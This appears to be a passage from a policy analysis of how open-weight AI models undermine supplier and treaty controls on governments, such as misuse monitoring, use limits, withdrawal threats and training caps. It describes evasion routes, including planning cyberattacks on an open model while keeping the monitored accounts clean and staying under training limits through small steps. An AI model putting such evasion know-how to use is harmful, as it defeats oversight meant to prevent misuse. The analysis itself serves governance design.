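| Filters, customer checks and misuse monitoring | Criminals and other private users | Misusers can switch, so little protection remains |
| Repair of the supplied model | The same users | Repairs protect honest users, but attackers can switch |
| Ban on copying and onward transfer | The licensed body and possible thieves | The current model has little lead left to protect, but the next one may |
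| Use limits on the supplied model | Government agencies | An agency can do forbidden work on its own copy of the open model |
| Threat of withdrawal | The government | A cut-off costs only the remaining advantages of the supplied service |
| Treaty duty that covers any model | The government | The duty still applies, but the supplier has no records of open-model use |
| Limits on training, with inspected data centres | The government and its developers | The limits keep most of their force, though open weights offer a better starting point |

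Open models weaken the threat of withdrawal even if the supplier can cut off access instantly. Suppose a government values the hosted service at 100 and the best open model at 85. It would lose 15 if the supplier withdrew the service, which would not deter it from breaking a promise if doing so would gain it 20. If the supplier also provides the computers, and the government has no others that could run the open model, the loss could be much closer to 100. The supplier can therefore keep some influence by providing computing power as well as the model, but only while the government has no other source of chips.

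Limits on the use of a supplied model are easier to evade, because a defence ministry can use an open model to plan cyberattacks and keep its official accounts for harmless work. A treaty that forbids the attacks, whichever model the ministry uses, would close this legal loophole. But inspectors would need evidence from outside the supplier's system, such as officials' reports of a breach of the treaty or traces on a victim's network.

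Limits on training don't depend on the supplied model being the best available. A government that downloads a finished model can run it at once, but to train a much stronger one it still needs many chips, a lot of electricity and skilled researchers, all of which inspectors have some chance of finding. The open weights would still give it a head start, so inspectors would have to count the computing used to train the original model as well as what the government added. Otherwise, a state could make a series of small improvements that each stayed below the limit.
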